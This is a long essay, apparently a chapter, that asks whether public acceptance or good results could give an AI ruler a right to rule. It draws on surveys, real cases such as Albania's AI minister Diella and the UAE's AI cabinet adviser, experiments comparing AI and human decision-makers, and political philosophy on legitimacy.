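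The other possible reason is optimism about technology. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, 78 percent of people in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. About half said so in Spain and Italy, and between 33 and 38 percent in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The countries fall into the same groups in IE University's poll. Support for AI legislators was highest in China, Spain and Italy came next with majorities in favour, and the other four countries had majorities against. Spain has free elections, yet its 66 percent support was not far below China's 75, so people can favour the idea without living under an authoritarian government.

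Optimism about AI also doesn't fully explain support for letting it decide. Britain and Japan are both parliamentary democracies, but support was 0.8 points higher in Japan. Japanese respondents were slightly less afraid of AI, slightly more convinced of its benefits and slightly surer that it could help them. Multiplying those differences by the effects that Pickering and colleagues estimated accounts for only about 0.1 of the 0.8 points. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps just a difference in how often respondents choose answers near the middle of the scale.

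Across countries, optimism about AI seems to explain support better than the absence of elections does. But China has both, and a sample of perhaps 250 people cannot show how much each contributes to support there. A pollster would have to ask the same Chinese respondents what they think of AI and of their congress, and see which answer predicts their support. Until then, the 75 percent figure is poor evidence that living under a results-based government prepares people to accept an AI one.

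### AI candidates at the ballot box

A few voters have been able to vote for an AI, or at least for a person who promised to obey one. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo. SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018) reports that he told passers-by that the town was ageing and that AI should determine its policies from city data. His posters showed a feminine android, but the "AI mayor" was a machine-learning program that was supposed to weigh citizens' petitions more fairly than politicians do, according to Akarinohon's *Tama, Tokyo*. Well-known former executives of SoftBank and Google backed him.

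Matsuda came third with several thousand votes. A news report preserved in News Sniffer's *Robot's mayoral race* confused him with his software, describing an artificially intelligent candidate "who went by the name Michihito Matsuda". If he had won, a human would have held the office and could have ignored the program at any time. He ran again in 2022 and got 516 votes.

Other AI candidates have done no better. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would gather policies from constituents. Endacott would sit in parliament and vote as they instructed. He won 179 votes, or 0.3 percent. The same summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that a chatbot would make his decisions, and won about 3 percent of the vote.

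Two of the 56 candidates in the Tokyo governor's election of July 2024 campaigned on AI. One registered as "AI Mayor" of the "AI Party". The other, the engineer Takahiro Anno, used AI to sort voters' suggestions and answer their questions, but stood as himself with his own manifesto. Machida City's *東京都知事選挙 候補者別得票数* (2024), the official count for one city in Tokyo, gives Anno 2,441 votes and "AI Mayor" 61, out of 215,903 ballots. Anno was a more credible candidate in other ways and got much more publicity, so AI does not explain all of the forty-fold gap. But the result is consistent with the British and Japanese survey, where people preferred AI that helps a politician to AI that replaces one. Anno won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament a year later.

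Elections underestimate how many people would accept an AI in office. The AI candidates were outsiders with no chance of winning, and many people who liked the idea would not have wanted to waste a vote on it. Voters may also have seen the campaigns as jokes. None of the programs had ever run anything, so voters had no record to reward, and a capable AI with years of good decisions might do better. Even so, the gap between 41 or 51 percent in a poll and 0.3 percent in an election is very large, and voters in safe seats have little to lose by voting for a candidate who cannot win.

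An AI that did win would also not be a case of results replacing authorization. The voters would have authorized it.

### Albania's minister for public procurement

Albania went furthest in giving an AI a title. Its government launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, whose party had won an election that May, announced that Diella would be minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) summarises the promise that Diella would assess every bid for a public contract independently and objectively, and that tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

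Tenders are a sensible place to try this, because officials who award contracts can take bribes or favour relatives. *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* reports that Rama defended the plan by calling Albania "a country of cousins". A program has no relatives to favour, but the people who build it, choose its data and write the specifications that bidders must meet can still take bribes.

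The presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times. So the real minister was Rama, who had won an election, and Diella had only the authority he chose to give it. When he presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

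In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into the National Agency for the Information Society, which had developed Diella. They alleged that a criminal network had rigged at least twelve of the agency's tenders, according to Wikiwand's *AKSHI public procurement scandal*. The Tirana Times reported that a court had put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest.

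IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes the investigation as of August 2026. Prosecutors accused senior officials of taking kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. They also suspected that someone had kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop appeals against the agency's tenders. Prosecutors were still investigating and had not yet indicted anyone. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Diella had not made any decisions, because eleven months after its appointment the government still had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. The case therefore does not show that Diella was corrupt or made a bad decision.

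On 17 November 2026 the government presented its new system of centralised procurement. Diella introduced it in a video message, and Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes the reform as moving the focus of procurement from procedures to results. It also reports Rama's assurance that technology will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions.

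Rama said that work on the new electronic system was only about to begin. Fourteen months after he promised a minister who would judge every bid, the government was describing a more limited role. Diella will pull a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect them for each bid. It is also "being prepared" to help with technical specifications, cost limits and the evaluation of offers. In the terms used earlier for central banks, this is an AI that advises.

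A voter who heard the speech at a launch with Diella on the screen could easily credit the AI with results it did not produce. Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the past year, and that 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. The government chose these figures, but if they are right, the results came from the work of human officials and new laws.

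Diella has had no power, so we can learn little from it about whether citizens accept an AI that does. The government's retreat may reflect public opinion, EU law, the scandal or the difficulty of building the system. Albania's case also shows that appointing an AI minister is not in itself evidence of rule by AI.

### The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser

The United Arab Emirates gave its AI a more modest title, which seems to match its intended role. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet, of a ministerial council below it and of the boards of all federal bodies and state companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*, the system would start in January 2026, supporting decisions and analysing them in real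 time.

The appointment went ahead. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that it has been in place since January. In April 2026 the government renamed the ministerial council the AI and Development Council. The council reviews policies and laws and makes recommendations to the cabinet (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*), so the AI there advises ministers who in turn advise the cabinet.

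The system's influence depends on how often its advice changes the cabinet's decisions, which official announcements do not show. An adviser whom ministers always follow has more power than a minister who needs someone else's signature. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies whose citizens do not elect the government. The case therefore shows that rulers who base their claim to rule largely on results find AI useful, but it does not show that the public accepts AI in government, because the public was not given a choice.

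The country's less ceremonial plans may matter more. Middle East AI News also reports that the government aims to use AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, in half of its sectors and operations within two years. A separate system is meant to speed up law-making by as much as 70 percent. An agent that refuses a permit without human review has more power over the applicant than Diella has ever had over a tender, even though the agent holds no cabinet post.

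## Experiments comparing AI and human decision-makers

Polls about AI in government mostly measure whether people like the idea. Vignette experiments can test step 4 of the argument more directly by checking whether people give an AI as much credit as a human for the same result.

### The same budget from politicians and from AI

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) studied German energy policy with a method two of them had first used in April 2019. In that earlier experiment, 572 people in Germany read about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. One group read that politicians decide, as they do now. Another group read that an AI decides alone, using all available data to deliver the best results. The rest read that an AI proposes a budget and politicians pass it. Everybody saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the decision-maker differed.

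Participants then scored input, throughput and output legitimacy separately, on scales from 1 to 5. For input, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput, they judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they said both whether the process would achieve the EU's goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted and agreed with the decision.

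The wind-power experiment asked nearly the same questions in the summer of 2022, using a sample of 1,205 Germans that matched the population in age, gender and education. Participants read that either an AI or a council of citizens proposed sites for new turbines, which a regional authority then had to approve. The table shows how many points the AI versions gained or lost compared with the version without AI.

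| | EU budget: AI decides alone | EU budget: AI proposes, politicians decide | Wind power: AI proposes, authority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Output: reaching the goals | −0.22 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Output: approval of the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

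People rated the AI that decided alone lower than politicians even on output, although both had produced the same budget. This is direct evidence against step 4. When humans made the final decision, people rated the AI lower only on input. Input was already the EU's weakest point, with its politicians scoring just 1.9 out of 5, and using AI lowered that score further.

The participants in 2019 were volunteers from an academic survey panel, and 59 percent had a university-level education. They weren't told what the AI would treat as the best result. Someone who doesn't know that has good reason to doubt an AI's budget, and might doubt it less after seeing ten sensible budgets.

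The wind-power experiment gave the human side an advantage on input by comparing the AI with a citizens' council, which Germany does not routinely use in planning. Lünich and colleagues think the gap might have been smaller if the AI had been compared with an ordinary planning office. The lack of a difference on the other measures may be partly because participants noticed little contrast between the two processes. Those who read about the AI rated technology's role in the process at 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 among those who read about the council.

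Half the participants in 2022 also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon. The quotation made no detectable difference to how acceptable they found AI. A threat might have made AI more acceptable, since Chu, Williamson and Yeung had found many people willing to give up elections for safety. But Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, so most Germans probably had the danger in mind already.

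### How much authority people would give an AI

*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) surveyed 1,115 Germans about giving AI six different degrees of power in government. Because it was a survey rather than an experiment, it can't show what causes support. Average support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support was lowest for an AI that takes decisions for politicians or stands for election, though about one respondent in ten was at or above the midpoint even there. Lünich and colleagues cite Haesevoets and others (2024) for a similar point, that worries about technocracy arise when AI seems to displace elected officials.

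König expected people who want experts to run politics to be keener on AI, since both are supposed to use knowledge to find the best solution. He found no such link in his main analysis. One explanation he offers is that these people have human experts in mind. If so, public acceptance of central bankers would not automatically extend to an AI that did the same job. The finding is not conclusive, because his measure of support for expert rule was only moderately reliable, and he did find a weak link with some alternative versions of it.

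### When people know how well the AI performs

People may give an AI with no known record less credit simply because they doubt that it works. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) removed some of that doubt by stating the AI's performance. The study asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about welfare applications. In the first two experiments, people chose between officials and an AI on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program").

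In the American version, officials took eight weeks to decide. The AI was between one and six weeks faster, but wrongly refused between 5 and 30 percent more applications. Participants rated all 36 combinations. An extra 5 points of wrongful refusals mattered about twice as much to them as an extra week saved (0.40 against 0.19 on a common scale). Saving a week therefore offset about 2.4 percentage points of wrongful refusals (0.19 ÷ 0.40 × 5). In the British version, which concerned the benefit Universal Credit, saving a week offset about 5 points.

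So people responded to an AI's results and were willing to accept some errors in return for speed. But when the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate as officials, the British average was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. This suggests a mild preference for humans that is unrelated to speed or accuracy, and that a moderately better AI could probably overcome.

In both countries, people who receive benefits (claimants) were about 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let an AI decide, a difference the averages don't show. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 points in Britain, even though the British participants earned a bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views about right. In a third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave speed about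 half as much weight as non-claimants did.

Welfare claimants have some reason for caution. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes Smart Check, a program that Amsterdam piloted to find possible welfare fraud. It gave each application a risk score and disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it in 2025. A poll of the whole public would mostly survey people such a program will never assess, so a majority could support an AI that the people it governs strongly oppose.

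Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, came closer to giving an AI a track record. About 9,000 respondents chose between pairs of human or algorithmic decision-makers that decided on pretrial release or bank loans. Each profile listed the crime rate among defendants or the default rate on loans, along with separate false positive rates (the share of people wrongly judged to be a risk) for white and minority people. The gap between those two rates measured unfairness, so a decision-maker that wrongly detained 10 percent of harmless white defendants and 18 percent of harmless minority defendants would have a gap of 8 points.

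Respondents cared most about efficiency and least about the fairness gap, which fits the idea that results matter a great deal when people compare decision-makers. But most survey respondents are probably more worried about becoming victims of crime than about being jailed by mistake. Like the non-claimants in the welfare experiments, they were judging the results mainly from the outside. They also only read a list of rates, which is much less than living under the decision-maker that produced them.

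### Better service and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how a better-performing AI affects people's view of the government that uses it. They recruited 1,201 people in Britain through an online panel and analysed 1,198 of them. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and party loyalty. Each participant read three descriptions of how the country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and the assessment of risk for bail. For each subject, participants were assigned one of five versions at random.

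The human version described slow work with occasional mistakes. The second version described an AI that did the routine work faster and at lower cost. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a problem. The table summarises the texts about tax and gives people's average sense of lost control, on a scale from 1 to 7, across all three subjects.

| Version | What people read about tax returns | Lost control |
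|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Officials check returns by hand, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | An AI checks returns in seconds, refunds arrive sooner and costs fall | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependence | The state has laid off its auditors, and those left cannot trace the AI's errors | 5.43 |
| Benefits but little chance of appeal | Overloaded officials approve its assessments unread, and it handles first objections itself | 5.36 |
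| Benefits and opacity | The manufacturer keeps the rules secret, and the AI gives no reasons | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people more likely to agree that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that anonymous forces decide things that affect their lives.

The gain in trust may partly reflect how Wuttke and colleagues measured it. They used two statements, one of which was that people can trust the government to make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that the AI made decisions faster. Some may have agreed more strongly because of what they had read about speed, without believing any more than before that the government acts in their interests.

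Adding any of the three problems pushed trust below its level in the human version, even though people still read about the benefits. Between 66 and 71 percent of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI. Among those who read only about human officials, 45 percent wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23 percent of those who read only about the benefits, perhaps because the AI in the story already met the demand.

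These texts said that officials could not reverse, challenge or understand the AI's decisions, but they also gave readers other reasons to distrust it. In the text about dependence, the AI made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people. The text about appeals ended by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", and the text about opacity reported suspicions that the AI favoured the wealthy. Part of the fall in trust may therefore be a reaction to bad results or strong language. To separate these effects, researchers would need a version in which the AI makes no mistakes but nobody can check it or take its power back. That version would also be the closest to the kind of ruler the argument is about.

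When Dong and colleagues told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a human, it had no significant effect on their preference between officials and AI, though the Max Planck Society reports a slight rise in trust. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, making appeals nearly useless had a large effect. The results may differ because people in Britain assume they can appeal against any official decision. They would then learn little from being told that they can, but would be alarmed to hear that they effectively can't.

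### "Failure by success"

Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe how an AI's good performance could eventually lead a government to lose public support. They start from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) hands a task to someone else (the agent) whom they cannot fully supervise. Principals want capable agents, but the more an agent's ability exceeds their own, the harder the agent is to check or overrule.

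1. An AI does routine work well, and trust in government rises.
2. The government gives the AI more work and lets its human specialists go.
3. Officials lose the ability to check the AI or to manage without it, and appeals to a human become slow or pointless.
4. The public notices. Trust and the sense of control fall, although the AI may be working as well as it did at the start.

Defenders of rule by results would expect nearly the opposite: years of good performance should turn specific support into diffuse support. If failure by success is real, those years could instead erode support, and by the time people objected, the government might no longer be able to do without the AI. People's initial approval would then be a poor guide to whether they accepted the later arrangement.

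The experiment supports parts of this sequence but does not show it happening. Different people read the different versions, and the typical participant finished the whole survey in six and a half minutes, so the experiment did not follow anyone from satisfaction to alarm as a government came to depend on an AI. Wuttke and colleagues used the texts about problems to stand in for what the public may learn later. But people might learn very little, or get used to the AI as they did to traffic lights. A tax system that made one visible mistake with thousands of refunds would probably draw more attention to its risks than one that worked quietly for years.

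### After the decision

In most of these experiments, the decision had no consequences for the participants. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) put participants' own earnings at stake. Participants earned money in three tasks that depended on luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them and pooled each pair's earnings. Participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would divide the money, learned the decision, and rated how fair and satisfactory it was.

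The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Ruled by Robots* (2022), a summary of an early version of the work, reports that over 60 percent of participants preferred the algorithm to a human decision-maker. To test whether fear of human bias drove this choice, Chugunova and Luhan gave the human a possible reason to discriminate, and concluded that it did not. Once participants had seen the decisions, however, they rated the human's more favourably than the algorithm's.

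How participants felt about a decision depended mainly on how much money they got and whether they could see a principle behind the division. If one player earned 9 euros and the other earned 3, a division of 6 and 6 treats them equally, and a division of 9 and 3 lets each keep what they earned. Most people would accept either as fair, whichever they preferred. Giving 3 euros to the player who earned 9, and 9 to the other, is hard to justify by any usual idea of fairness, and participants reacted very badly to decisions of that kind.

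This is the most favourable result for AI in any of these experiments, since most people chose it when their own money was involved. But people who choose an algorithm in advance may still think less of its decisions than of a human's, and a poll taken beforehand would miss this. The stakes were also small, and participants faced only one decision, so they had no chance to gain or lose trust over time.

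An MIT-led experiment, reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), examined losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision by people who opposed it. The 181 American participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Whichever way they voted, all of them then saw a decision that went the other way.

Before learning the outcome, about half the participants explored a display of other people's views. An AI had interviewed these people about their lives and predicted how strongly each would support the proposal. Participants could click on a person and hear parts of that person's interview. The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to give the AI a 45-minute interview themselves beforehand.

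Seeing the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and not significant at the usual level. Being interviewed made people feel more heard but did not clearly raise their trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust from 0.71 to 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who were interviewed felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

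The AI in this experiment asked questions and made predictions but did not decide anything, so the result is little evidence of whether people would accept an AI as ruler. It suggests that AI can strengthen throughput legitimacy by helping people see why others disagree with them. But the researchers had arranged the outcome and selected the people in the display so that their average support would match it, which means the majorities were not real. Participants therefore trusted a decision more after seeing evidence selected to justify it. One participant who had not seen the display correctly complained that the process was "rigged". A government or an AI that controlled such a display could win trust in the same way without deserving it.

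### Experience that the participants did not have

None of these experiments tested how people feel after years under an AI that has governed well. Participants read a text, looked at some figures or spent an hour or two with a program. They mostly judged administrative tasks, such as checking forms and assessing risk. In the EU budget experiment, the AI had full authority over a large political decision but no track record.

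This matters because the argument from results-based governments is about long experience, like that of Singapore's voters with the People's Action Party. An unfamiliar AI that gets slightly less credit than a human official might get more credit once people have seen it work. The experiments can't rule this out because they show how people react to AI when it is new or imaginary. That makes them a reasonable guide to how people would react when a government first uses AI, but a weak one to how they would react after twenty years.

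The evidence is also narrow in place and time. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4 percent used survey experiments. The United States accounted for 28 percent of the works and China for 8 percent. The German experiments on the EU budget and wind power, and the first two on welfare in the United States and Britain, took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People who now use chatbots every day might answer differently, as might people who have never been able to vote their rulers out.

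A better test would follow the same people for several years. A government could have an AI make one kind of decision in randomly chosen towns, and improve the human service in the other towns until it was equally fast and accurate. Researchers could then ask people whom the AI or an official had refused whether they accepted the decision, and compare the two groups. They would also need to ask whether people wanted to keep the power to remove the AI.

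König's survey gives a hint of how everyday experience with AI might affect support for it. People who were optimistic about AI in general were much more willing to let it handle administration or help politicians decide. This optimism was less than half as strongly linked to willingness to let AI replace politicians, for which people's ideas about democracy mattered more. If good experience with AI makes people more optimistic about it, their support for using it in tax offices could grow a good deal, and their support for replacing politicians with it much less.

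## Whether acceptance or good results create a right to rule

Surveys can show that people accept a ruler, and a country's record can show that the ruler governs well. Step 5 of the argument treats these facts as a substitute for authorization, which is justified only if they give the ruler a right to rule. There are two ways to argue that they do.

The argument from acceptance:

1. The people under this ruler accept it.
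2. A ruler whom people accept has the right to rule them.
3. So this ruler has the right to rule.

The argument from results:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. This ruler makes better decisions than anyone else would.
3. Whoever makes the best decisions has the right to rule.
4. So this ruler has the right to rule.

The evidence from China and Singapore bears on the factual premises, but the moral premises, that acceptance or better decisions create a right to rule, need a separate defence.

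A right to rule can mean either a state's permission to enforce its commands or its power to create duties by issuing them, a distinction Enoch draws in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. Suppose a city bans parking on a street. It has the permission if it may tow the cars, and it also has the power if a driver would do wrong by parking there even when no warden is around. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, counts a state as legitimate only if it has both the permission and the power, and nobody else may impose such duties on the same people.

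### From acceptance to a right

Weber's idea of legitimacy as belief is useful to social scientists because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, faith in a political order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. But anyone who concludes from that faith that the ruler has a right to rule confuses sociological legitimacy with normative legitimacy.

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thinks Weber's definition is also bad social science. Some of Weber's followers defined legitimacy as a system's capacity to make people believe in it. On that definition, Beetham points out, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations rather than anything wrong with how they ruled.

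Beetham proposes three conditions instead. Rulers must gain and use power according to established rules, the rules must fit beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and people must have shown their consent through a public act such as voting or swearing an oath. Researchers can check all three without asking anyone whether the government is legitimate. Legitimacy can also fall without any change in people's beliefs. Beetham thought Britain's electoral system was losing legitimacy, for example, because the seats parties won matched their votes less closely than before, in a country that believed in representation.

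Chinese officials say that the party governs by the people's choice. If citizens agree that power should come from their choice, Beetham would check whether China's rules give them one, and an approval rating of 90 percent cannot show that they do. A defender of the party could point to local elections and people's congresses, since Beetham allows each society its own ways of expressing consent. But because he judges a government by its own society's standards, a government that met all three of his conditions might still lack a moral right to rule.

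Simmons argues against the premise that favourable attitudes create a right to rule. If they did, a government could give itself that right by indoctrinating its people, or lose it because someone had deceived them about the government. Simmons accepts that free and informed consent might create a right, because a person who consents acts to give someone else a claim. A person can have a favourable attitude without doing this, just as someone can admire a plumber's work in a neighbour's kitchen without hiring the plumber.

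Democracies also have trouble meeting this standard. Few people have ever consented to their state, and Song notes in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that views like Simmons's imply that virtually no state is legitimate. Voting does not supply the missing consent, since nobody tells voters that casting a ballot counts as a promise to obey. Simmons distinguishes a state that is good to have, which he calls justified, from one that has a right to rule a particular person. Good results could justify Singapore's government in this sense without giving it a right to rule a given Singaporean, but the same is true of Denmark's government and a given Dane. So Simmons gives a strong reason to reject the argument from acceptance, but not a reason to prefer elected governments.

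### Acceptance that the ruler produced

Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state must be able to justify its power to everyone over whom it claims authority, and that success in dominating them is no justification. He adds the "critical theory principle" that people's acceptance of coercive power does not help justify it if that power produced the acceptance.

Suppose a company runs a mining town, owns its only newspaper and has guards keep other papers out. The miners accept the company's rule because they believe it pays the best wages in the region, but the newspaper has never printed what other mines pay. Their acceptance is sincere, but it does little to justify the company's rule because the company has kept out newspapers that might have shown them they were wrong.

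Williams admits that real cases are harder, because it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Every state runs schools, and most teach children to respect the constitution. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test, which is whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is hard to reconcile with Williams's wish to draw standards from politics itself. The principle may therefore need a different defence from Williams's, but the miners' case suggests that it is sound.

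Nobody can test whether the Chinese government would keep its support without force, and the evidence is mixed. The state censors the news, and people in Shanghai gave more loyal answers after their party secretary fell from power, so the government's power probably produces some of the support. But approval in Beijing also changed with air quality, which residents could judge for themselves.

AI could make it easier for a ruler to create public acceptance of its own rule. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) describes how search engines, social media and chatbots shape what people believe and want while carrying messages between them, and can adjust to each user. A government AI that also answered citizens' questions about the government would be in the position of the mining company's newspaper, except that it could tailor what it said to each citizen.

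### Free, informed and revocable acceptance

Song has the best reply to Simmons. States by their nature make and enforce laws, so someone who affirms a state affirms its rule and cannot resist that rule without self-contradiction. Indoctrinated support is worthless, but so is consent obtained by trickery or threats. Song argues that if the right safeguards can make consent binding, they can do the same for support.

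Song's safeguards are demanding. People must support the system itself because they think it is right, not only because they like its policies or benefit from them. They must give this support freely, without deceit, manipulation or inducements, and be able to withdraw it at any time. The table compares these conditions with the evidence from China and Singapore.

| Condition | China | Singapore |
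|---|---|---|
| Support for the system itself | Just over half in the 2020 list experiments, which may be too low | About four in five are satisfied with how democracy works, though perhaps because of its results |
| No fear | Many people stay away from protests out of fear | 84 percent felt free to vote as they wished |
| No deceit or manipulation | Doubtful, given censorship and the ban on discussing the party's past mistakes | Partly met: the government vets newspapers' controlling shareholders, but opposition parties can campaign |
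| Freedom to withdraw support | People can change their minds, but acting on it is risky | Voters can withdraw support safely, but have never removed the government |

A citizen who backs the government because her income has doubled is giving specific support, which on Song's account does not create a right to rule. Years of growth might persuade her that the system is right, but then her conviction, rather than the growth, would create the right to rule, and that conviction would have to be free and informed. Most of what people call performance legitimacy therefore does not create a right to rule.

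Singapore comes closer to meeting the conditions than China does, largely because it holds contested elections. Song's account does not strictly require elections. In principle, a people with a free press and nothing to fear could affirm a ruler they had never voted for. But without elections, it would be hard to tell whether they did or when they stopped. The reply is therefore of limited use to someone who wants acceptance to replace authorization.

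It is also unclear whether contradicting oneself breaks an obligation. A man who praises strict diets and then eats cake is inconsistent, but he has not given anyone the right to take the cake away. Song would answer that diets, unlike states, do not claim authority over people. Even so, affirmation binds only those who give it. If 70 percent of a country freely affirmed its ruler, that would not give the ruler a right over the other 30 percent.

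### A doctor who is always right

Philosophers who reject the argument from results dispute different premises. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the American philosopher David Estlund, notes that many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that a small elite knows them. Neither denial is very convincing as a general rule, because a policy that causes a famine is worse than one that prevents it, and some people understand famines better than others. The premise that whoever decides best may rule deserves the most attention.

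Suppose a doctor is always right about how much of a drug a patient should take. The patient, judging for herself, picks the right dose 80 times out of 100. If she always follows the doctor's orders, she gets all 100 right. If she follows them only when she agrees, she still gets only 80 right, because she disagrees exactly when she is wrong.

The philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea. *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (Himma 2007) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe its three parts. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it orders, such as a patient's reasons to get well. Its orders should replace their own judgment, not just be one more thing to weigh. The normal way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that the other person will act better on those reasons by obeying than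 by deciding alone. Raz calls this the service conception, because a legitimate authority serves the people it governs.

Raz's theory supports a successful government's authority less than it first seems to, because each person must do better by obeying than by deciding for himself, and this must hold for each kind of decision. The doctor's record with doses gives her no authority over whom the patient marries, and might give her none over a pharmacist who doses himself equally well. Likewise, a national growth rate does not show that a particular farmer does better by obeying an order to give up his land.

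Raz's test also compares following an authority with deciding alone, not with following a different ruler. Two equally good doctors would both pass, as would almost any competent government that tells people which side of the road to drive on, so the test cannot settle which of them should be in charge. Critics add that Raz confuses knowing best with having the right to rule. He replied that this objection shows only that knowledge is not enough for political authority, not that it is unnecessary. But if knowledge is not enough, the argument from results needs something more.

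### Whether results are all that matters

Richard Arneson holds that the right to rule depends only on results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Steven Wall think a government's legitimacy depends on how close it brings society to an ideal of equality in people's lives. Giving some people more political power than others doesn't make the government less legitimate if it achieves more equality overall. On this view, an unelected ruler, including an AI, could have a right to rule.

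On this view, an equal say has no value in itself, but many philosophers consider it among the most important kinds of equality. Arneson can answer that an equal vote is little comfort to someone whose life is bad because voters made poor choices. This disagreement is about values, so evidence about growth or approval will not settle it.

Arneson's view also does not automatically favour unelected rulers, because a good record alone does not establish that a ruler does better than the alternatives. Amartya Sen found that democracies prevent famines, and the Condorcet jury theorem shows how a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If three voters each have a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, the chance that at least two of them are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65 percent. With 101 voters it is about 98 percent. The theorem assumes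 that voters judge independently and do better than chance, which may not be true of real voters.

### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. He replies to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

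Suppose the doctor breaks into the patient's house and forces her to take the right dose. The patient was foolish to refuse it, but most people would say the doctor wronged her. The order was good advice because the doctor was right about the dose, but being right did not give the doctor permission to enforce it.

Politics differs from this case because refusing to pay tax hurts other people, while refusing a pill may hurt only the patient. To make the cases more alike, suppose the patient has a dangerous infection and the doctor orders her to stay at home. Somebody may have to keep her there, but that doesn't show that this doctor should have the power to do it. If knowledge were enough to give a doctor that power, dozens of equally knowledgeable doctors in the town would have it too. A public health officer can confine the patient because the law gives the officer that job.

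Estlund holds that a claim to authority must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means those of all reasonable people. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), he applied this test to the economist Bryan Caplan's ideas about giving economists or college graduates more political power. He thought the ideas failed because some citizens could reasonably doubt these groups' judgment, given the history of such claims, though he did not say that there were strong reasons for doubt.

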